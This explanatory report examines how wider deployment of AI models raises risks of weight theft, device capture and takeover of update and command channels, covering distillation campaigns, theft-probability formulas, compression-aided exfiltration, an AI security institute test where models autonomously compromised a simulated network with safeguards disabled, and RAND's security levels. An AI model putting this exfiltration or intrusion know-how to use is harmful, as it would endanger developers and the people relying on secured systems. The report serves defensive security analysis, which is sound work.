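# How Wider Deployment Affects the Security of AI Model Weights and Control Channels

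## What is being protected: weights, copies and control channels

An artificial intelligence (AI) model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very large file of numbers called its weights. During training, a computer processes huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the model's answers. To run the model, a computer loads the weights into memory and uses them to calculate an answer to each request. The weights contain what the model learned in training, so anyone who has the file also has the model's abilities.

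Deployment means putting a trained model to work. A developer can run the model in one guarded building and let customers reach it over the internet. It can also place copies with cloud companies or customers, or inside cars, drones and robots. Wider deployment brings the model to more people and lets it work without a network connection. It also changes who could copy the model, who could steal a machine that runs it, and who could send that machine commands. The breadth of a deployment therefore depends on the number of copies of the weights, devices, organisations with access, channels through which someone can change or direct the running systems, and sites. A site is a group of copies that share guards, staff and a network, so one break-in can reach them all.

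### What a thief needs

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for its study of weight security, which also set out five security levels for grading a developer's defences. The study puts the weights first largely because a thief who steals them avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. RAND used an estimate that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, the money that trained GPT-4 would pay for more than fifteen trillion tokens of output.

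Besides the weights, the thief needs computing power and the model's architecture, which specifies how many layers of calculation there are and how they connect. The architecture is unlikely to delay the thief for long, because it is far shorter than the weights, many engineers have to know it, and one of them can memorize it. RAND adds that a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

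That leaves the computing power. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI that anyone may download, gives an idea of how much is needed. It has 2.8 trillion weights, and according to Vast.ai's guide *Kimi K3*, one server with eight Nvidia B300 processors can run it. Few households could afford such a server, but plenty of companies and any government could. The programmer Simon Willison put the download at 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per weight, which would fit on a single hard drive (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and is a former OpenAI board member, told US senators that the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes, which makes smuggling it out hard but possible (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

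The thief's copy also runs without most of its owner's limits, because most of them are not in the weights file. A company that serves a model over the internet uses separate software on its own machines to check accounts, filter requests and answers, keep logs and cut off customers who break the rules. Some limits are in the weights, such as a trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can change these with further training. Toner counts this freedom to modify the model among the thief's gains.

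### From one data centre to public release

In the narrowest deployment, the developer keeps the model in a single data centre, controls the machines and is the only party that can change what runs on them. Customers send requests and receive answers through an application programming interface (API), the standard way for one program to call on another, without getting access to the weights. There are still many copies of the weights, because every group of processors that answers requests must hold them in its memory, but all the copies are at one site.

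In the next step, the developer deploys the model on several companies' clouds, and those companies hold the machines. The developer still chooses the model version and the software around it, but each cloud company controls the firmware and the software that divides each machine among its tenants. Every added cloud brings administrators and technicians whom the developer did not hire.

A bank or a ministry may want the model on its own servers, which RAND calls on-premises deployment. The customer then holds the machine, and the customer's administrators decide what to install, so they can put off a new version from the developer for a year. The developer cannot see the requests sent to the model unless the customer agrees to report them.

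Anyone near a device in the field may have physical access to it, whether an owner, a passer-by or, in a war, the enemy. The operator controls the device remotely through two control channels. The update channel carries new software, firmware or weights. Devices commonly install an update only if it has a valid signature, made with a secret number called the signing key. The command link carries orders to a running system, including the order to stop.

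RAND's study does not cover this case. It considered five settings, from training to on-premises deployment, and assumed models so large that a defender has a fair chance of noticing when someone copies the weights out. A model small enough to fit in a robot lacks that protection. Eight billion weights at four bits each take up four gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Such a model is usually much less capable than the largest ones, so its theft is also a smaller loss.

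The last step is public release. Anyone can then hold a copy of the weights and change it. The developer can't change those copies, but it can publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

An operator can lose possession at one of these steps and still keep control. A company that can update ten thousand robots overnight no longer possesses them, but it has more control over them than a developer has over one server in a customer's basement. An intruder can target the update channel that gives the company this control.

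### Theft, capture and takeover

Three things can go wrong. Theft means obtaining a usable copy of the weights without permission. Capture means physically taking a device that holds a model. Takeover means gaining the power to change or direct systems that remain in their owners' possession.

Suppose a company runs two thousand delivery robots, each steered by a model that runs on the robot itself. An intruder gets into the company's office network and copies the model's weights from a development server. The weights have been stolen, but the company still has all its robots and controls them, and it may not discover the theft for months, if at all.

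Suppose instead that two men capture a robot by lifting it into a van. If the robot stores its weights in encrypted form and its hardware guards the key well, they may never get a usable copy, and the other 1,999 robots will keep making deliveries. It would be a takeover if someone obtained a dispatcher's password and sent the whole fleet to the wrong side of town. The company would still have its robots, and the intruder would not have seen any weights. Takeovers have happened to larger systems. RAND recounts that in 2015 attackers used deception to get employees' credentials at a Ukrainian power company and gained control of part of the grid.

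A breach of one can lead to a breach of another. Someone who captures a robot may be able to extract its weights, or a key that other robots trust. But weights, copies and control channels need separate defences, because better protection for the robot's memory would not have secured the dispatcher's password.

They also differ in what the victim can get back. Once someone has stolen a secret, the owner cannot make it secret again. Even if the thief is arrested, the owner may have no way of knowing how many copies exist. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. It also lists the older case of DVD encryption, which became permanently useless once its decryption key leaked.

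In a takeover, the owner loses control but can sometimes regain it. The robot company can change the dispatcher's password, issue new keys and reinstall the software if it still has a working channel to the robots. If the intruder has used the update channel to lock the company out, staff may have to visit two thousand robots one by one. Regaining control doesn't undo what the robots did in the meantime, but the chance of regaining it makes recovery worth preparing for. Capture falls in between. The company may or may not get its robot back, but it can withdraw the keys and permissions that the robot carried, a step known as revocation.

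### Distillation

Much of the argument in 2026 about stolen American AI concerned distillation, which doesn't involve copying the weights. A developer sends many requests to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. Toner traces the technique to Google researchers in 2015 and points out that it is ordinary practice. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model against its terms of service.

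Distillation produces a new model with its own weights, and it still requires engineers, processors and the rest of a training operation. Toner judges that it can shorten or replace some phases of that work but cannot steal a model wholesale. RAND nevertheless lists distillation among its 38 routes to the theft of weights, because the outcome may be a working equivalent. The list also includes model extraction, in which someone uses a model's answers to calculate its actual weights. This is closer to theft than distillation is, and would be theft in the full sense if it recovered a whole model. Researchers have used it to recover one component of several OpenAI models. RAND's experts disagreed widely on whether it could ever recover a whole model, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

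Distillation needs many answers, and therefore many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only around 26 a day per account, which many honest customers would exceed.

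On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation issued a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies had reportedly reached the models directly, through cloud providers and through resellers that hide who the customer is, and had switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. They had also used a grey market of intermediaries to get around regional bans, the agencies said.

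A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the US accusations about distillation unfounded. Four of the companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). China's commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

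The claim that large-scale distillation took place seems well supported, since OpenAI and Google had also reported it. Its importance is less clear. The agencies called it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, but five months earlier Toner thought it unlikely to be even the main reason they keep up. The advisory also contains at least one careless error. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, so either the dates or the list must be wrong.

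Exposure to distillation grows with the number of accounts, not the number of copies of the weights. A developer with a single, tightly secured copy is fully exposed if the public can buy access, while a thousand copies on isolated machines with no outside users are hardly exposed. Wider deployment increases exposure indirectly, in two ways. Selling through several clouds gives distillers more places to open accounts, and no single provider sees the whole campaign, which is why the agencies want providers to share what they find. A customer who runs the model on its own servers can also collect answers without the developer counting them. The agencies' other two recommendations, watching for suspicious patterns of use and altering the answers given to suspected distillers, would not stop someone from copying the weights themselves.

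### Open release

Moonshot AI published the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and anyone may download the model, modify it and run it locally (Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The company's model card, *Kimi K3*, also describes the architecture. Everything a thief would have to steal from another developer is therefore public. RAND excludes such models from its study because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download an identical one. Moonshot AI cannot undo the release, because copies that people have already downloaded would keep working even if it took the file down.

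A developer can also distill a closed model and then release the result openly. The US agencies say that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3's model card lists scores of 88.3 for Kimi K3 and 88.0 for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and 43.5 and 53.3 on a set of very hard academic questions. If the agencies are right, the public can now download some of what Anthropic kept behind its API, although nobody took Fable 5's weights. The scores can't show how much, because Moonshot AI also designed a new architecture and did its own training.

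Openly releasing a model's weights removes the need to keep those weights secret, but it doesn't secure the devices that run the model or the channels that control them. If the delivery company had built its robots on a freely available model, the intruder in the office network would have found no weights worth copying, unless the company had trained the model further for its own streets. The men with the van would still have a robot and any keys stored on it, and the person with the dispatcher's password could do just as much damage.

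## How the chance of theft grows with the number of copies

A common argument against wide deployment is that a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, and no place that holds a copy is perfectly secure. On this view, each extra copy gives thieves another chance, and with enough copies somebody will almost certainly steal one.

All copies of the weights are identical, so a thief needs only one. A simple estimate of how the chance of theft grows with the number of copies assumes that every copy needs a separate break-in, that all copies are equally well protected, that failures in different places are independent, and that a stolen model keeps its value. None of these assumptions is quite true, and correcting them raises the estimated risk in some cases and lowers it in others.

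### The basic calculation

Suppose a developer keeps its model at n sites. Each site has the same chance p of losing the weights in a given year, and what happens at one has no bearing on the others. A single site gets through the year without a theft with probability 1 − p. All n sites get through with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the chance of theft at one site in a year, p, is 0.1%, or one theft every thousand years on average. This number and all the other inputs to the calculations below are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 1% with ten sites, 9.5% with a hundred, 50% with 693 and 63% with a thousand. While this chance is small, it is close to p times the number of sites, so doubling the sites roughly doubles it. The growth slows later because some years would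 have two or three thefts and others none.

The risk of theft adds up over years as it does over sites, because an owner cannot get stolen weights back. Ten sites over five years make fifty site-years, with a 4.9% chance of at least one theft.

The n in the formula is the number of sites, and one site can hold thousands of copies. If a developer installs another hundred servers in its guarded data centre, n stays the same, though p may rise slightly because more servers need more technicians and produce more discarded disks. At 0.1% per site, a developer with 10,000 copies in three data centres has a 0.3% chance of theft in a year, while one with a hundred copies, each at a different customer's office, has a 9.5% chance.

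### Unequal sites

In practice, some sites are much better guarded than others. In another example with ten sites, nine each have a 0.1% chance of theft, and the tenth, perhaps a customer with a small IT department, has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.999^9 × 0.95, or about 5.9%. Without the weak site it would be 0.9%. Halving the risk at all nine good sites would lower the total only to 5.4%, while halving it at the weak site alone would lower the total to 3.4%.

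*System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), by the economist Hal Varian, gives a reason to expect weak sites to stay weak. It compares systems whose safety depends on everyone's combined effort, on the best single effort, or on the worst. A dyke is of the last kind, because water comes in at the lowest point. Varian showed that in such a system, the party with the least to gain from security relative to its cost sets the level for everyone. The others have little reason to do better, and the system becomes less reliable as more parties join.

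Model weights don't fit this pattern exactly, since the nine good sites still add some risk. But the incentive problem still applies. A developer whose weights are stolen may lose the benefit of a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while a customer that lets them be stolen loses mainly the developer's goodwill, so it has much less reason to pay for guards and monitoring. The developer could make the customer liable for a loss or pay for the customer's protection itself.

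RAND's 38 routes to theft include stealing additional, less secure copies, which it groups with other attacks that bypass the main defences. A forgotten backup, a test server or a researcher's working copy can be a weak site even at a company that has never shipped its weights. RAND advises keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems with strict access controls. This lowers n, but the larger benefit is probably that the company has to find its weak copies.

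The formula also assumes that someone attacks every site. Breaking into a well-run network has usually taken skilled people weeks or months, and a spy agency with staff for only one such operation would choose the easiest target. The risk would then depend only on the weakest site, so adding equally secure sites would not increase it. The number of sites would still matter, because a longer list of customers is more likely to include a careless one. If one site in a hundred is careless, a developer with ten sites has about a 10% chance of having at least one careless site, and a developer with 300 has about a 95% chance.

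### Flaws that open every site

A single flaw can also expose several sites at once. Ten customers may run the same operating system, buy the same brand of firewall and serve the model with the same software from the developer. Anyone who finds a weakness in one of these can get into all ten sites.

Let c be the chance that thieves find and use such a flaw in a given year. With probability c, every site is open. With probability 1 − c there is no such attack, and the sites face their separate risks as before. The total chance of theft is

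c + (1 − c)(1 − (1 − p)^n)

With c at 2% and p still at 0.1%, the chance of theft is about 3% for ten sites and about 64% for a thousand. With ten sites, the shared flaw accounts for two of the three percentage points, and the developer would face that same risk with a single site. With a thousand, the flaw adds little to the total because separate break-ins already make a theft likely.

| Number of sites | All at 0.1%, independent | One site at 5%, the rest at 0.1% | All at 0.1%, plus a 2% shared flaw |
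|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 14% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 65% | 64% |

The number of sites matters more than the number of copies, and in a deployment of modest size the weakest site matters most. One site with a 5% chance of theft adds about as much risk as 51 ordinary sites with a 0.1% chance each. With more ordinary sites than that, their combined risk exceeds the weak site's, although a deployment that large may well include more than one weak site.

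Security specialists have argued for more than twenty years about the risk of many computers sharing the same flaw. *CyberInsecurity* (2003), by Daniel Geer and six co-authors, made the best-known case against relying on one system. Nearly all desktop computers ran Microsoft Windows, so a single flaw could expose most of the world's machines at once. The paper compared this to a monoculture, a crop of near-identical plants that one disease can destroy, and urged the use of more varied systems. Critics replied that variety is expensive and that few organisations have the staff to maintain several systems well.

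For the theft of weights, the critics seem to have the better argument. Variety prevents one flaw from exposing every site, but a thief who wants the weights needs only one site. In the example above, each site has a total risk of 2.1%, most of it from the shared flaw. If the ten sites instead ran ten different systems, each with its own unrelated 2.1% risk, the chance of at least one theft would rise from 3% to 19%, because thieves would have ten separate sets of flaws to look for. Variety might also lower the risk at each site, since attackers have less reason to study rare software, but that risk would have to fall to about 0.3% to bring the overall chance back to 3%. The monoculture argument is much stronger for a fleet of devices that run the same model, where the damage grows with the number of devices an attacker can reach.

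Shared flaws are getting cheaper to exploit, however. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix some time before users receive the update, so outsiders can read about a weakness that everyone running the program still has. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Lee reported that GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable model, turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. This raises c in the formula for anyone who relies on common software and is slow to update it.

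### The record of leaks and thefts

The two leaks RAND cites both happened after a company had given copies to outsiders. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a link to them on the message board 4chan, which let anyone download them. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model named Miqu to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said it was a compressed version of an old model, leaked by an overenthusiastic employee of one of Mistral's early customers.

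Neither company reported a break-in. Someone who already had the file, or could get it from a colleague, apparently passed it on. That kind of leak takes no technical skill, and many defences against outside intruders don't prevent it. It also becomes more likely as the number of recipients grows. If a thousand people receive a file and each has a one in two hundred chance of sharing it, the chance that nobody shares it is below 1%.

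The two cases are therefore good evidence that wider access leads to leaks, but weak evidence about well-guarded sites. Meta was giving LLaMA to academics it barely knew, and it openly released a successor within months. Mensch said Mistral had also distributed its old model quite openly. A developer that considered its weights a national secret would presumably choose recipients more carefully.

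There is no comparable record of outsiders breaking in and taking a leading model. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is consistent with RAND's count of one or two leaks if a leak by an authorised recipient is not counted as theft. No confirmed case seems to have emerged since then, as of early December 2026. The American agencies' advisory of September 2026 accused Chinese companies of collecting models' answers through accounts, but it did not accuse anyone of copying weights.

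The public record includes only thefts that somebody both discovered and disclosed, so it doesn't show that p is close to zero. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. An owner that does notice may keep quiet to avoid worrying investors and customers, and a government that has stolen a model also has strong reasons to keep the theft secret. Nobody knows what share of thefts becomes public.

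Even a complete record of thefts would be too short to show that p, the yearly chance of theft at one site, is low. To show with 95% confidence that p is no higher than 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 site-years without a theft, such as 300 sites for ten years. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, and the developers of closed models do not publish how many sites hold their weights. The early years are also a poor guide to the present, because p depends as much on who is attacking as on a site's defenses. Models have since become far more valuable, and both attackers and defenders have changed their methods.

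Because data were scarce, RAND asked experts to judge how feasible each route to theft would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, and published rough averages of their answers. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes. RAND included a route if it found a real attack that had used it or, for some newer routes, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge. This is a reasonable way to find missing defences, but it doesn't supply a yearly probability, and any precise value of p in the formula is made up.

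The formula is still useful for comparisons. A developer doesn't need to know p to see that a customer with no night staff is riskier than the developer's own data centre, or that fifty more such customers would raise the chance of theft. The formula is least reliable for showing that a particular deployment is safe enough.

### How much the size of the file helps

To steal a model's weights, an intruder has to get into a site and then get several terabytes of data out. RAND counted on that size to give defenders a chance of noticing.

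The size of the weights alone does little to prevent theft, because a good office connection can carry a terabyte in a day. Size matters more when defenders limit how much data can leave the servers and investigate anything unusual, because an intruder then needs a long time to get a large file out and must stay hidden throughout. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression could shorten such a transfer from months to days, although their main tests used models far smaller than the leading ones.

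The same paper examined three defences and favoured a hidden mark in the weights, which is easy to add and helps an owner trace a leaked copy. Mensch said the leaked Miqu file carried such a mark. A mark may deter an employee who fears being identified, but it does little to deter a foreign intelligence service and can't bring back a leaked copy.

The large size of a weight file protects it most at sites that are already well guarded. A developer can strictly limit the traffic leaving its own data centre, but it can't be sure that a customer running a copy has done the same. An employee with access to the machines may also be able to carry the file out on a disk, which would bypass limits on network traffic.

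### How long a stolen model stays ahead

Another objection is that stolen weights may not stay valuable for long, because open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, improve quickly. If a free model will soon be as good as the stolen one, few people would take great risks to steal it, and the owner would lose less if they did.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open model's delay by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, with the same score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open models were about two to six months behind when they were released.

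Other measurements give longer delays, especially for hacking. Epoch AI found an average delay of four months for general ability since January 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found a delay of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models and found a smaller delay on short, separate tasks than on long attacks against a simulated network.

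*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trail by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. If so, public tests understate the gap, and a stolen model would stay ahead of open models for longer than those tests indicate.

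Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. A thief who got into a developer's own network might find one of those models and gain more than three months. In this respect, the customer sites that wide deployment adds are less attractive targets, because they hold only what the customers were sold.

A lead of a few months can also matter a lot. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By November, two OpenAI models could break into a hardened one. Someone who stole the best model in November would have had a much more capable tool than someone who waited for a free equivalent of April's best.

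The objection is partly right. Stealing a model does less lasting damage when open models are close behind, and much less when the model is already out of date. But developers keep producing new models, so there is always a current one to steal, and an intruder who stays hidden in a network can take each new version as it arrives. A short lead over open models reduces the damage from each theft but does not make theft less frequent. Because older models are less damaging to lose, developers can reasonably limit the harm from wide deployment by sending them to the less secure sites and keeping the newest at the best-guarded ones.

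### Cheaper attacks

The same progress that makes stolen models go out of date also makes break-ins easier. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports the results of the institute's hardest network test so far. Zero Energy is a simulated network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research, which makes it a fair stand-in for many organisations that might hold a valuable model. The institute had deliberately left a way in for the models to find in earlier tests, but it left none in this one, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

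In a UK cyber test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a typical successful run cost $168 and took a little over 15 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and almost 43 hours with GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute that ran the test had not seen models do in its earlier tests.

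The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network had automatic defences but no security staff to watch for intruders and respond to them. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they still had no passwords. The test is therefore better evidence about moving through a network after getting a foothold than about breaking in from outside. It provides no evidence on whether the models could have escaped notice while copying several terabytes.

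The models had no internet access, which made the task harder. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This could have made the task easier or harder, because there was less to search but also fewer mistakes to exploit. The institute considers the result a minimum for what these models can do.

At these prices an attacker no longer has to choose one target. A thousand runs at $168 each would cost $168,000, roughly a year's pay for one senior security engineer. The case in which extra sites of equal strength add no risk depended on a shortage of skilled people, and that shortage is easing. As it eases, conditions move closer to the formula's assumption that every site faces its own attempt every year. Attackers would still run a risk, since each failed attempt might alert a defender who could warn the others.

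Attackers also need a model that will carry out their requests. The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has safeguards against this kind of use. Open models generally have few lasting safeguards, because anyone with the weights can remove them, and the institute's July tests of open models met little resistance. If open models stay six or seven months behind in hacking, one roughly as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could be available to download by the middle of 2027. A thief who stole GPT-6.2 Astra's weights before then could use them to attack other sites sooner.

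Defenders can use the same models. The leading developers have them first, so they can find and repair flaws in their own networks before attackers get comparable tools. A small customer that holds a copy of the weights may have nobody to do this work, so easier attacks are likely to raise the risk most at the sites that were already the weakest.

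## Security levels for model weights and where the leading developers stand

A developer deciding whether a site is secure enough to hold a particular model has to know which attackers the site could stop. RAND's 2024 study offers a scale for this with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to the scale in their policies, and the Financial Times reported in December 2026 how OpenAI and Anthropic score on it.

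### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 worked at leading AI companies and four had previously done so. Six worked on information security for governments, six came from the security industry, and two specialised in insiders who misuse access their employer gave them. With their help, RAND sorted attackers into five grades. The first three are amateurs, opportunistic professional hackers, and crime syndicates and insiders. The fourth covers ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies, each of which can run more than a hundred a year. The fifth covers the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

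RAND then estimated, for each of its 38 routes to theft, how likely a single operation of each grade would be to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. Success meant a useful step towards the weights, which could still be far from a complete theft. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. Getting a trained agent hired by the company, for example, scored 1 for the three weaker grades, 3 for an ordinary state operation and 5 for a top-priority one. Defences against a route begin at the first security level whose attackers scored above 1, so defences aimed specifically at planted employees begin at SL4. Eight of the 38 routes are, like this one, probably out of reach for everyone except states.

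Each score describes one attempt against one company. RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success, so even a score of 1 can mean a serious risk for a developer with many sites.

RAND defines each level by a goal. A system meets SL3, for instance, if it can probably stop crime syndicates and insiders. RAND published a benchmark for each level, a list of measures that its experts considered roughly the minimum for reaching the goal. It did not intend the benchmarks as a formal standard, and nobody can be certified to SL3, so two competent reviewers may grade the same company differently. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

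### What each level demands of a site

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main demands on the places that hold weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption where possible, a log of who opens the weights, mostly ordinary cloud data centres |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Servers only, never laptops; the company tracks copies or searches for them |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few centrally managed locations, on machines that no other organisation shares |
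| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading states | Physically separate setups, with hardware that limits how much data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, with sealed devices for production use |

At SL2 a company must either prevent stray copies of the weights or regularly search its network for them. RAND considers centralising the weights in this way a prerequisite for many other controls. This is not hard to combine with cloud deployment, because standard cloud data centres already satisfy SL2's rules on guards and visitors. On-premises deployment is more difficult, because a developer needs a customer's permission to search the customer's network. Production servers must also receive security updates within 21 days at SL2, and critical ones within seven days at SL3, so a customer that postpones maintenance past these deadlines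 puts its site below the corresponding level.

From SL3 upwards, the benchmark allows a developer to keep its model weights in only a small number of locations. Weights stored in a cloud must be on a network reserved for sensitive data. Every route from a public space to the machines must pass through at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Staff should search for intruders about once an hour and for hidden devices about once a month. Each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. A developer could meet these requirements at three data centres, but putting the weights in three hundred customers' offices would take three hundred approvals and as many guarded buildings. An ordinary office server room would not have the required doors or checkpoints.

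SL3 also stops authorised staff from reading the weights directly. They may use software that runs or trains the model without revealing the weights, or work on an isolated network in a room where nobody can bring in a storage device. Another option is a server that limits its output, for example to 400 kilobytes an hour, RAND's figure, at which a one-terabyte file would take about 285 years to leave. On a customer's server, the customer's administrators could normally remove such a limit. The benchmark also bars third-party services from accessing the weights. That is hard to reconcile with an ordinary on-premises sale, even though RAND meant its levels to cover on-premises deployment.

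At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. It calls for confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted in memory while the model runs, and for hardware that limits the total data leaving each protected setup, which can be one machine or a whole data centre. RAND's tentative limit is 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 34 million tokens of plain text a day, enough for 34,000 answers of a thousand tokens each.

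A popular service would need far more answers than that, and therefore many setups. But if twenty setups each send out 5% of the model's size a year, the total equals the size of the whole model. To keep the total at 5%, a developer would have to limit each setup to 0.25%, and the service would be back to 34,000 answers a day. RAND says that choosing the right limit needs more research. Its experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them extremely useful and almost free of side effects, while others called them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

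RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet SL4, partly because the developer's hardware would need at least a room of its own. SL4 also requires guards and electronic systems that stop any one or two people from reaching the machines without further approval. It calls for a central security team of about a hundred people. A developer can spread that team's cost over all its sites, but it must pay for the separate room, guards and special hardware at each one.

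SL5 keeps the weights on a network with no outside connections, and at most 50 gigabytes of data may leave it each month by any means. Armed guards are always present, and nobody works on the system alone. Customers could not use a model this isolated, so for production RAND allows the weights to leave the network inside a sealed device that can run or fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights. RAND expected both public services and on-premises customers to rely on large numbers of these devices. In 2024, however, it knew of none and judged SL5 impossible. Even a perfect device would not make sites cheap, because the benchmark requires each device to be kept inside an SL4 setup.

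### How many people may have access

The SL3 benchmark also limits how many people have access to the weights. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights under an output limit, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless far fewer people have access, for example in the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

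The case for giving only a small number of people access is that people are easy to recruit, and each additional person with access is another potential target. RAND's experts estimated that a crime syndicate would have a 60% to 80% chance of getting useful help from an employee of an average technology company through bribery or persuasion. The recruiter can hide whom he works for, and the employee may believe he is doing a harmless favour.

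The argument against strictly limiting access to the weights is that it would slow a developer's work, including safety research. Researchers use the weights daily to find faults, make the model faster and study how it reaches its answers, and RAND acknowledges that much of the popular software for this work gives them full access.

The risk of giving more people access depends on what that access allows. People who can only submit jobs and receive small results can steal little, so having more of them adds little risk. The stricter experts have the better argument about people who can read the weight files. RAND takes a similar view and suggests that tighter software interfaces would remove much of the conflict between security and productivity.

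Wide deployment makes it harder to keep a low limit on the number of people with access. Twelve customers with three administrators each would add 36 people to those on the developer's own staff. The developer also knows much less about these administrators than about its own employees. SL3 calls for thorough screening of people with access every six months and a programme that encourages staff to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data out, which found that in almost 40% of cases somebody had noticed something wrong before the arrest. A colleague at a customer's office might also notice something wrong, but would need to know that the developer wanted them to report it.

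### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic has its own scale, AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and its ASL-3 is easily confused with RAND's SL3. The company first applied ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons capable of mass casualties, though it had not established that the model needed the protections.

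Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 security controls the company added. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Company devices block unapproved software. Anthropic also began to limit how much data could leave the systems that hold the weights, but it called these limits preliminary and expected them to become tight enough only over time. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security, close to the 5% that RAND's SL3 benchmark recommends for a large company.

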